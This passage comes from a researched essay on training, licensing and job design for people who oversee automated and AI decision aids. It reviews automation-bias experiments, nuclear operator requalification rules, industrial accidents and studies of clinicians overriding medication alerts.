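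A later experiment with 45 people found the same limit after a longer interval. Each person trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults or sometimes misdiagnosed them, and returned a week later for a three-hour test. Those who had trained on missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave a false diagnosis. The differences in trust from training disappeared during the test.

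False diagnoses also seem harder to handle than missed alarms. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to a perfect aid, then either removed its advice or made it wrong. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy much more than missing advice did. A course consisting only of missed alarms, which are easy to stage, would therefore prepare operators for the easier problem.

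Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function of the aid. Operators of an aid that detects, diagnoses and recommends would therefore need at least three sets of exercises. The AutoCAMS results also strengthen the objection by Hawley's team that crews learn to spot only the incidents they rehearse, because the students did not generalise even from one function of an aid to another.

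### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

The largest of the Berlin experiments tested whether experiencing one false diagnosis makes people less likely to follow the next. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 students work with the aid for up to two hours. The aid gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start. It later gave all of them a false diagnosis after five or twenty correct ones. Two of the 44 students who had experienced the early error followed this later diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44.

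This study is the best support for the method because it concerns false diagnoses and measures errors as well as checking, although it did not test training, since the early failure came during the session itself. The students' trust dropped sharply after that failure and took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as trust returned. They looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% among the students who had not seen a failure. This suggests that a habit of checking can outlast the distrust that prompted it.

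The size of the effect is much less certain. The Berlin experiments used similar students and versions of the same simulator, but the share of participants who followed a false diagnosis varied widely, even among those who had never seen one before.

| Experiment | False diagnoses met before the test | Followed the false diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | None | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | None | 18 of 42 (43%) |
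| Reichenbach and colleagues | None | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | One, at the start of the session | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The students in the last two rows had to pass a 45-minute practical test of manual diagnosis before taking part, which may explain some of the variation. Results without exposure varied between experiments by more than the difference that exposure made. Nobody can use these figures to predict how many errors a course would prevent in a real control room.

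The participants were also students in their twenties with only a few days' experience of the plant. Manzey and colleagues think engineering students resemble the people who use such aids, but they acknowledge that their sessions compressed into hours what develops over months and years at work. The results are therefore little evidence that operators who check well for two hours after one failure would still do so in their fourth month of night shifts without another.

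*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Manzey and Parasuraman's review of earlier studies, is less encouraging. It concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. The two positions can both be right if exposure to failures weakens the bias without removing it, which is roughly what the 2 students out of 44 suggest.

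### Looking without seeing

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 students followed a false diagnosis from the aid, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid's diagnoses were correct.

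Reichenbach and colleagues investigated this by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asking what the student had seen. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had not checked everything. Four had opened all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly, and three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

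An operator who checks and then errs may have only gone through the motions of checking, rather than weighed the evidence and preferred the aid. A course that rewards trainees for completing every step can make this worse, because they can learn to click through the steps without taking in the answers. An instructor might do better to have trainees say what a reading should be if the aid is right, then read out the actual value. That exercise seems sensible, but the Berlin group did not test it.

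### The risk of teaching distrust

Seeing the aid fail in training may also make operators too suspicious of it. In the 2008 experiment, the aid missed two faults out of ten. Few employers would buy an aid that missed so many, so trainees who took the exercise as a fair sample would expect far more errors at work than they would encounter.

Suppose an aid is wrong in 20% of training cases, and an odd reading is four times as likely when the aid is wrong as when it is right. In training, the aid has a 50% chance of being wrong when that reading appears. If the same aid is wrong in only 1% of cases at work, the chance falls to about 4%. An operator who learned in training to override the aid at that reading would be mistaken about 24 times out of 25.

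At a realistic error rate of 1%, a trainee would have to work through about a hundred cases to meet one error. It is more practical for instructors to include extra errors, tell trainees that they have done so, and teach them to treat an odd reading as a reason to check further rather than to override at once. The AutoCAMS results give some reassurance, because students who had met an early failure looked at more of the necessary readings and did not take significantly longer to decide. However, Reichenbach and colleagues did not report how often these students rejected correct diagnoses, so the students may simply have become more willing to override.

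### Onboarding with examples of a model's errors

Machine-learning researchers have developed their own version of failure-exposure training, which they often call onboarding. A life-support simulator has a short list of possible faults, but a model that answers questions or classifies images can err in too many ways to list, so the researchers use data on the model's past answers to choose which errors to teach.

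One approach is to train operators on a small set of carefully chosen examples. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) assumes that a person who meets a new case recalls the most similar training example and applies its lesson. The paper's algorithm picks examples that would lead such a person to make good decisions about when to rely on the model. In a test with crowd workers on questions that required combining several facts, workers who drew the right lessons from the examples did better. Those workers may have done well without the training, so the result is weaker evidence for the method than it first appears.

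Another approach is to describe the errors in words. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) suggest that these descriptions should be simple, cover common or serious errors, and tell people both whether to rely on the AI and how to override it if it is wrong. "The model has trouble with complex cases" would not meet these criteria because it gives the user nothing to act on.

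Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures of whether a pattern of errors is worth teaching:

coverage = the model's wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ all its wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong in a large test, 20 of them linear equations, and gets another 40 linear equations right. The pattern "linear equations" has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.5. A user who learned to reject every answer to a linear equation would catch a fifth of the model's errors and reject two right answers for each wrong one.

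Stringham and colleagues searched a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, the minimum they considered worth teaching. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had five such patterns, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so even a user who learned it perfectly would have no warning of the rest. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that this kind of onboarding becomes less useful as a model's errors become rarer and more scattered.

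The direct evidence on results is mixed. According to Stringham and colleagues, the method in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) improved people's accuracy when an image-recognition model helped them classify pictures, but not when GPT-3.5-turbo helped them answer exam questions. Stringham and colleagues think poor descriptions of the model's errors were partly to blame. When they tested the clustering method behind those descriptions on patterns they already knew, its average match never exceeded 3.25 on a five-point scale. Giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better.

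The researchers also thought that the earlier experiment had measured the wrong thing, because a person may correctly suspect the model and still get the question wrong if she does not know the answer. They therefore asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and made the same 20 decisions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

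Some of that improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice, since there was no control group. The teaching also misled people on certain subjects. Their accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. Students using AutoCAMS made the opposite mistake and failed to extend a lesson to another function of the same aid. People can evidently generalise too little or too much from a list of known errors.

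Whether predicting the aid's failures is enough depends on the job. In the 2026 experiment with two candidate answers, people who rejected a wrong suggestion still gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. A clinician who distrusts a dosage recommendation needs to choose another dosage or ask a colleague, but the refinery operator can cut the feed without knowing exactly what has gone wrong.

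Software updates also make this kind of training difficult. If a user of GPT-3.5-turbo had learned its five weak areas in school mathematics and then switched to GPT-4o, at least four of the five warnings would no longer have met the threshold for teaching. A user who still followed them would have rejected mostly right answers. The new model could also have had weaknesses that the old course did not cover. An employer who relies on this training therefore has to test each new version for its characteristic errors and retrain staff when those errors change, which is feasible only if the supplier announces its updates. Older automation with fixed rules is easier to train for, because a level calculation that depends on one gauge will fail in the same way until somebody rewires it.

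## The case for licensing operators and retesting them on a schedule

Even if an employer trains its operators on an aid's errors and retrains them after every update, nobody outside the employer may have checked that the training worked. The Army's certification of Patriot crews showed that an employer's own assurance can be unreliable. Supporters of licensing want somebody outside the employer to set the standard. They argue that where a mistake could harm the public, operators should pass an examination before they start work and again at fixed intervals, and that those who fail should come off duty until they pass.

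Practising for an event that may never happen costs money every year and brings no visible return, so a manager who needs savings has good reason to cut it. A legal requirement prevents such cuts. A license can also give an operator more authority. American rules allow a nuclear plant to depart from its license conditions in an emergency only if a licensed senior operator approves first.

The nuclear power industry has gone furthest in licensing and retesting operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators individually, and each license covers one facility and specified controls.

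### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light depended on the electrical command to the valve, not on the valve's position.

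Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators cut them back because the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and they had been trained not to let it fill. But the reactor was losing water, and about half of its core melted. The operators had believed a wrong indication and overridden automation that was right.

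The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, blamed operator training among other causes. The operators had practised on the manufacturer's simulator, which could not show the pressuriser level rising while the reactor's pressure fell, as happened in the accident. The commission also found that a candidate could fail the emergency procedures section of the licensing examination and still pass on the average mark.

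Candidates from Three Mile Island had scored above the national average on the operator licensing examinations. The accident is therefore an awkward basis for arguing for licensing, since the operators already had licenses. Supporters reply that the examinations tested the wrong things. That is fair, but it means the benefit of a license depends almost entirely on what examiners ask candidates to do.

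A Nuclear Regulatory Commission amendment that took effect in May 1987 set requirements for simulator training and for operating tests on simulators (Federal Register, 1994). Power plants moved to simulators that reproduce their own control rooms, so operators could practise on the same layout of gauges and switches they would use in an emergency.

### How a reactor operator gets and keeps a license

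An applicant takes a written examination and an operating test. The federal regulation *§ 55.40 Implementation* (eCFR) requires the NRC to prepare and grade both by the criteria in a manual called NUREG-1021. The written examination for operators has 75 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 80%. Senior operators, who direct the others, answer another 25. In the operating test, applicants carry out individual tasks and then work as a crew through simulated faults and accidents. Some of the individual tasks come closest to testing an override, because the usual method fails partway through and the applicant has to notice and find another.

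A plant may write the examination itself and submit it to the NRC for review. Much of the NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025), a collection of answers to plants' questions, deals with keeping the examination secret. Anyone who knows its content may not coach applicants on technical matters, and examiners may not reuse a simulator scenario, even the next day. One plant asked whether its locked examination room could have removable ceiling tiles. The document also mentions an allowance for failing an applicant whose marks indicate a pass, roughly the reverse of the problem the Kemeny commission found.

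Applicants who fail must wait two months before applying again, and six months after a second failure, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 55.35*, the rule on repeat applications.

Once licensed, operators enter a requalification programme that lasts up to 24 months and then starts again. eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* requires them to pass a comprehensive written examination in each programme and an operating test every year. The license expires after six years. To renew it, an operator must have a satisfactory record and have passed the tests.

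The rule lists 27 operations and faults to practise, 12 every year and 15 every two years. Plants may use a simulator for any they do not perform on the real equipment. The yearly items include controlling the water supply to the steam generators by hand during start-up and changing the reactor's power by at least 10% under manual control. Those practised every two years include a malfunction of an automatic control system and a failure of the nuclear instruments. The list combines the practice without automation that advocates of unaided skill want with the practice on faulty automation that advocates of failure-exposure training want. A plant need not follow the list if the NRC approves a programme based on the plant's own analysis of the job.

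An operator must also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep the license active (56 or 60 hours, about 11% of a full-time quarter). After a lapse, she must work 40 hours under the direction of a licensed colleague, including a full tour of the plant and the handover between shifts, and the plant must certify that her qualifications are current. These hours should restore her knowledge of the plant's present condition, but they do much less to restore skills she rarely uses, because she may spend all 40 hours watching a reactor that runs normally.

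Under the rule, if an operator fails, the NRC "may" require more training before she returns to licensed duties, and each programme must offer faster retraining to people who need it. The new rules for advanced reactors are stricter: eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires that an operator who fails or does not complete the requalification examination be removed from duty until she has finished any necessary retraining and passed a retake.

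### Chemical plants, pipelines and airlines

American chemical plants and refineries that handle large quantities of dangerous substances follow a much lighter rule, 29 CFR 1910.119. Employers must train operators in the process, its hazards and its operating procedures, including emergency shutdown, and give refresher training at least every three years. Employers must also record each operator's training and how they checked that the operator understood it. But the rule does not require a pass mark, a simulator or an outside examiner, so an employer could satisfy it with either a hard practical test or a short quiz.

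The rules for pipeline control rooms, 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 195.446 for hazardous liquids, are more specific about what training must cover. Companies must use a simulator or tabletop exercise to train controllers to recognise abnormal conditions, including those likely to occur together or in sequence. Every calendar year, at intervals of no more than 15 months, they must review the training programme and test a communication plan for running the pipeline manually. Separate qualification rules require companies to evaluate controllers individually, but let each company choose how often.

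Airline pilots must fly regularly and pass scheduled checks. Under the standard American rules, a pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A captain must also have passed a proficiency check in the previous 12 months, and either a second check or an approved simulator course in the previous six. Many airlines follow an approved alternative with different intervals. Since 2019, recurrent training has included flying by hand after the airspeed readings become unreliable, which is much like the refinery operator's situation with the stuck gauge.

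| Who | On what | How often | After a failure or lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operator | Written examination; operating test on a simulator | Written examination in each cycle of up to 24 months; operating test every year | NRC may require retraining before return; 40 supervised hours after too few shifts |
| US airline captain | Manoeuvres and emergencies, usually in a simulator | Check every 12 months, with a check or simulator course every 6; three landings in 90 days | No airline flying until the captain passes the check or regains recent practice |
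| US pipeline controller | Company's evaluation of the controller's tasks | Company chooses the interval | May do the task only under a qualified person's observation |
| US chemical-process operator | Employer's own check that the operator understood the training | Refresher at least every 3 years | The training rule specifies no consequence |

Only the first two occupations combine a fixed retest with a minimum amount of recent work. A retest can show whether an operator handles a fault correctly on the day, while a minimum number of shifts or landings keeps her familiar with ordinary operation between tests. Most hospital clinicians who use a decision aid already do the ordinary work every day, so they would still need a test that includes wrong recommendations.

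### What happened at Texas City

The hypothetical refinery column described earlier has a real counterpart at BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers there were starting up a distillation tower about 52 metres tall and filled it for hours while the outlet stayed closed. Its level gauge covered only the bottom few metres and showed the level slowly falling, although the liquid was close to the top. Liquid overflowed through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

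The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found that BP had cut the refinery's central training staff from 28 to eight and halved its training budget between 1998 and 2004. Operators had no simulator on which to practise start-ups or other abnormal situations. In most earlier start-ups of the unit, they had filled the tower higher than the procedure allowed. The Board recommended training by people who knew the process and could assess each trainee's competence, and practice in handling abnormal situations on simulators or similar tools.

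All this happened 13 years after the refresher-training rule came into force. Supporters of licensing can reasonably say that a rule without a test allowed a company to run down its training unnoticed. An outside examiner watching crews perform a simulated start-up would probably have seen them overfill the tower, because overfilling had become a habit, which regular work on the unit had reinforced.

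The operator at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and was running three units. The flow into the tower and the flow out appeared on different screens. A better-trained operator might have compared them, but a rested operator who saw both flows on one screen might have done so without special training. The accident is strong evidence against letting employers decide alone how much training is enough, but weaker evidence that licensed operators would have prevented it.

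### Does licensing make operators better?

No randomised trial has compared control rooms run by licensed crews with those run by unlicensed ones. The record in nuclear power looks favourable, as unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per US reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. However, the industry also rewrote its emergency procedures, improved its equipment and began to share lessons from accidents during those years, so the fall cannot be attributed to licensing alone. Shutdowns also often have causes unrelated to the crew.

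Pass rates are more direct evidence, but of something narrower. When the NRC began testing already licensed operators itself in the late 1980s, a little over 80% passed, and by 1991 the rate had risen to about 90%. The early results show why retesting matters, because nearly one in five working operators did not meet the standard and their plants might not otherwise have known. The rate may have risen because operators became more competent or because plants learned how the NRC set its examinations. In 1994 the NRC stopped requiring every operator to pass a test it conducted, and plants took over most of the testing.

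The NRC still oversees how plants test their operators. Its inspectors aim to observe the control room and requalification training every quarter, and a regional examiner follows up on the results of each round of examinations. The NRC can also request copies of a plant's tests or conduct its own. This is much more oversight than the Army had for its Patriot crews, but a plant that writes, runs and marks its own tests has some interest in a high pass rate.

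An experiment at the Halden research simulator in Norway shows that licensed crews can still make mistakes when an indicator misleads them. In the International HRA Empirical Study, which compared methods of predicting human error, 14 licensed crews dealt with a leak inside a steam generator. Towards the end, seven of the crews faced a relief valve that stayed partly open while its indicator showed it closed, much as at Three Mile Island. None of them ordered the backup valve shut within the five minutes the researchers allowed. The other seven crews had an indicator that correctly showed the valve open, and all of them acted in time.

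Decades of licensing had not made experienced crews quick to reject a false indication of the best-known kind in their industry, although the five-minute limit was short and the type of display was unfamiliar. Similar crews performed perfectly when the indicator was right. All these crews could therefore get full marks on a test in which every instrument is accurate, but that test would not show whether they would override a wrong one.

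Research on other occupations gives little extra support. The White House's 2015 report *Occupational Licensing* concluded that most studies had not found that licensing improved quality or safety, although quality is difficult to measure. Many of the licenses in those studies required only one examination, so the studies are a poor guide to a system with yearly simulator tests, but they do suggest that a certificate alone achieves little. For supporters of licensing, the useful part of the nuclear model is the repeated practical test, and the evidence that this test improves performance is plausible but indirect.

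### Cost and predictable tests

Retesting is expensive. American nuclear plants commonly rotate their crews so that each spends about one week in every five or six in training. With six crews, this takes up about 17% of the operators' working time, and the plant must also pay for instructors and a simulator. Initial training typically takes 18 months or more. A large power station can afford this more easily than a small hospital that uses a decision aid to read a few scans a night.

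Keeping examinations secret makes licensing more expensive. Plants complained to the NRC that they needed too many instructors because those who had seen an examination could not teach the applicants. The NRC replied that it was unlikely to relax the restriction in general unless the industry could address the agency's concerns about public confidence.

These precautions exist because candidates prepare for the test they expect. The NRC tells plants to consider whether applicants could predict an examination from a similar one elsewhere. Its example is two sites with the same owner, 20 miles apart, that hold examinations a month apart. But its manual no longer includes the restrictions on repeating questions from training quizzes and from the two previous licensing examinations. Some repetition is hard to avoid, since good scenarios take time to write and a plant can have only a limited number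 of important faults, so trainees may come to recognise the scenarios, as with Patriot.

Varying the scenarios doesn't fully solve the problem, because crews in a simulator know that something will go wrong. An operator who can diagnose a stuck gauge 15 minutes into an annual test, when she is alert and suspicious, may still miss it at four in the morning after months without a fault. Examiners can therefore test her vigilance less reliably than her knowledge of the plant or her choice of action once she has spotted a problem.

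Teaching to the test is less harmful when the test resembles the job. If an examination contains wrong recommendations like the aid's real errors, a plant that drills its staff to pass will also teach them to check the aid. But the AutoCAMS experiments suggest that if the examination is so narrow that operators expect only missed alarms, they may pass every year without learning to question a false diagnosis.

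### When the software changes

Nuclear licensing suits a plant whose equipment changes slowly and whose owner controls the changes, though the rules allow for some change. Part 55 requires operators to know about modifications to the plant, and the newer Part 53 requires the simulator's models to match the reactor's most recent fuel load. A plant must also promptly correct differences between the simulator and the real plant, or justify leaving them.

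An AI aid may change much more often than its operators are tested. If the supplier releases a new version every three months and operators take a practical test once a year, they will pass a test on only one of the four versions they use that year. Retesting them on every version would quadruple the number of tests. A license that covers "the aid" without naming a version would be easier to administer, but it would certify that operators know behaviour the aid may no longer have.

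When a manufacturer produces a new variant of an aircraft, aviation regulators decide how much additional training pilots of the earlier variant need. This process failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and the short computer course that pilots took to convert to the new variant did not mention it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The pilots held valid licenses, but no examiner had tested them on the software they needed to override. Before the aircraft returned to service in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration required simulator training that covered it.

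A similar system for AI aids would sort updates by how they affect the operator's job. A faster version with the same pattern of errors might need only a notice. If a new version misread a type of scan that the old one read well, operators would need new practice cases and a retest before relying on it. The chemical-plant rule already does part of this by requiring employers to inform and train affected operators before starting up a changed process. But licensing operators would not force suppliers to announce their updates.

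### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

American nuclear regulators have recently focused more on flexibility than on AI. Executive Order 14300, from May 2025, required the NRC to overhaul its regulations. The NRC's panel discussion slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), list a revision of Part 55 alongside new frameworks for advanced reactors and microreactors. The agency expected to propose the revision in April but didn't do so until September.

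*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists ten changes, including added "flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff". Others concern earthquakes, reporting and decommissioning, and none concerns AI. The final rule was due by 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), so the existing requirements for yearly tests and quarterly shifts still apply to today's power reactors. The NRC also began updating its guidance on training simulators in April 2026 to follow a new industry standard, according to PRIA's *NRC Refines Rules for Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026).

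The NRC's rules for advanced reactors, Part 53, published in March 2026, allow more flexibility. They require a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months but do not prescribe a yearly operating test or a minimum number of shifts. Each plant proposes its own examinations and programme for keeping operators proficient, and the NRC approves them.

The training rules in Part 53 and the requalification rules in Part 55 do not mention AI. A 2024 joint paper on AI by American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators discussed human factors but set no requirements. The chemical-plant rule dates from 1992 and has no specific provisions for software that recommends actions. A plant that introduces an AI aid therefore has to cover it under its general duties to train people for their jobs. The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers but sets no examination for them.

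Under the new flexibility, a plant that designs its own programme can retest operators when the software changes instead of waiting for a fixed date. It can also propose fewer or easier tests, and the NRC would then have to judge from the plant's own analysis whether they are enough. For AI aids, it seems safer to set a maximum interval between tests and also require an extra test whenever the aid's errors change.

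Part 53 also creates a lighter category, the generally licensed reactor operator, for plants that have "no reliance on humans to implement core safety functions", as Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) puts it. Under eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, the plant runs the examinations and proposes how often to repeat them. It may waive an examination if its approved programme allows. An operator who fails the requalification examination must still come off duty until she passes a retake.

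This arrangement makes licensing stricter the more safety depends on the operator, which is a sensible principle for decision aids too. A refinery's own tests may be enough if an independent device cuts the feed before the column overfills, since an operator's failure to override the aid would then mean some lost production. But if the refinery relies on the operator to catch the aid's mistakes, an outside examiner should watch her catch one.

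## The case for fixing alarms and job design before relying on training

Many human-factors specialists want employers to fix alarms, displays and workload before relying on training, because an operator can pass a demanding examination and then go back to a job that nobody could do well. She may watch a quiet screen for hours or receive alarms faster than she can read them.

Bainbridge put the limit on effective monitoring at about half an hour. People who favor fixing alarms and job design first therefore expect a job that depends on constant vigilance to fail eventually, however well trained the operator is.

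Workload also limits what training can achieve. Suppose checking an alarm properly takes three minutes. An operator who receives one alarm every ten minutes spends 18 minutes of each hour on checks. If she receives one every two minutes, she needs 90 minutes per hour. Even if a course taught her to check each alarm in two minutes, checks would fill the whole hour and leave no time for other work. Her employer would have to remove some of the alarms or hire someone to share them.

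People who oversee AI can face the same shortage of time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and to concentrate on borderline cases. This suggests that an instruction to check everything is a poor job description, although the workshops recorded participants' opinions of the task and did not measure how many errors they caught.

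### How oversight rules can protect a bad system

A rule that assigns someone an impossible job may be worse than useless. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person will check it, and can blame that person when the algorithm fails.

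Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work and said that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so an officer who checked its matches perfectly would have rejected 24 out of every 25. The people who bought the system had more influence over the outcome than the officer who was blamed for it. The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director also focused on the last person who could have intervened.

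Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping. If an aid is right 95% of the time, a perfect operator overrides it once in 20 cases. Pressure to disagree more often would probably lead her to override more correct recommendations. Green instead proposes improving an algorithm that needs constant correction, or no longer using it. Under Green's proposal, an agency would also have to publish a written justification before adopting an algorithm, including experimental evidence that people can oversee it, and win public approval.

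Some of Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms poorly comes from lay people in online experiments and from judges who use risk scores, so it may not apply to a control-room operator with independent instruments. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too sweeping. But the argument about blame does not depend on that claim, because managers can shift blame onto an overseer even if the overseer is competent.

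### Whether overseeing wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further than Green and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They discuss AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask the user to approve some of them. Within one session, a user who has to approve many requests in a row develops what they call approval fatigue and stops reading the requests closely. Over a longer period, people who delegate their work lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

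Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' approvals. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training will reward plans that are easy to skim, and the next version will be harder to oversee.

Most of their remedies change the job. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate people between aided and unaided work, and divide long tasks among several overseers. They would not ask people to approve work they benefit from, or set output targets that penalize careful checking. Developers would ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgment, and would group related actions so the user can assess them together.

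The evidence for these claims is uneven. The paper draws partly on programmers' accounts of their own boredom and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measured whether professional overseers miss more errors after months in the job. Hospitals have far more data on a related problem, because they have sent clinicians automated alerts for decades.

### How many alarms are true

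Alarm fatigue means that people respond more slowly or less often after many false or unimportant alarms. It can look like carelessness, but the share of alarms that are true depends on three numbers that no instructor can change. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that set off the alarm. Specificity is the share of normal cases that do not. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real problems. Then:

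share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a hospital uses an alarm with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity to monitor 10,000 patients for a condition that 1% of them have. The alarm sounds for 90 of the 100 patients who have the condition and for 495 (5%) of the 9,900 who don't. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are true, even though both accuracy figures seem high.

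Ignoring most of these alarms can be reasonable. There are 5.5 false alarms for each true one, so if a nurse cannot tell them apart, responding to all of them is worthwhile only if missing a real case is more than 5.5 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. This is obviously true for a life-threatening infection, but often not for a warning about two drugs that a patient has taken together for years.

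In laboratory experiments by the psychologist James Bliss, most people roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine. This habit is understandable but a bad compromise, because a nurse who responded to a random 15% of the alarms would attend to about 14 of the 90 real cases.

Designers can do much more than trainers to raise the share of alarms that are true. Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would remove 396 of the 495 false alarms, and nearly half of all remaining alarms would then be true. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of true alarms only to 17%. Using the alarm only in a group in which 10% of patients have the condition would raise the share to 67% without any change to the software.

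### What clinicians do with medication alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, but doctors dismiss most of the warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimated that clinicians override about 80% of interaction alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, and in some of them experts also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The results varied very widely between studies.

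| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |
| Kidney function | 74% to 97% | 27% to 88% |
| Older patients | 2% to 87% | 14% to 57% |

An "appropriate" override does not always mean the alert was wrong. Reviewers also accepted reasons such as a plan to monitor the patient, and in those cases the interaction may be real and the doctor may have handled it well. The false override rate is therefore hard to work out from these studies.

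A later study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, shows how poor the alerts can be. Reviewers considered only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, so a doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right more than nine times out of ten. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

Other studies found that doctors often override warnings inappropriately. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78% of them, and reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care, where the hospitals had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Reviewers sampled overrides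 from the doctors who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. Some of the rest exposed patients to heart damage or dangerously low blood pressure.

Doctors who see many worthless alerts may learn to dismiss good ones too. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested this idea in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, so two more per visit would roughly halve acceptance. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

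Clinicians who saw more patients were not less likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues also did not find that acceptance declined in the months after a new reminder appeared, although they could examine only six reminders and 46 clinicians. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study when they propose tracking how fatigue affects acceptance. The study supports sending fewer and less repetitive alerts, but it gives little support to the idea that overseers tire over time. Because it was observational, some clinicians may have had patients for whom more of the reminders were unsuitable.

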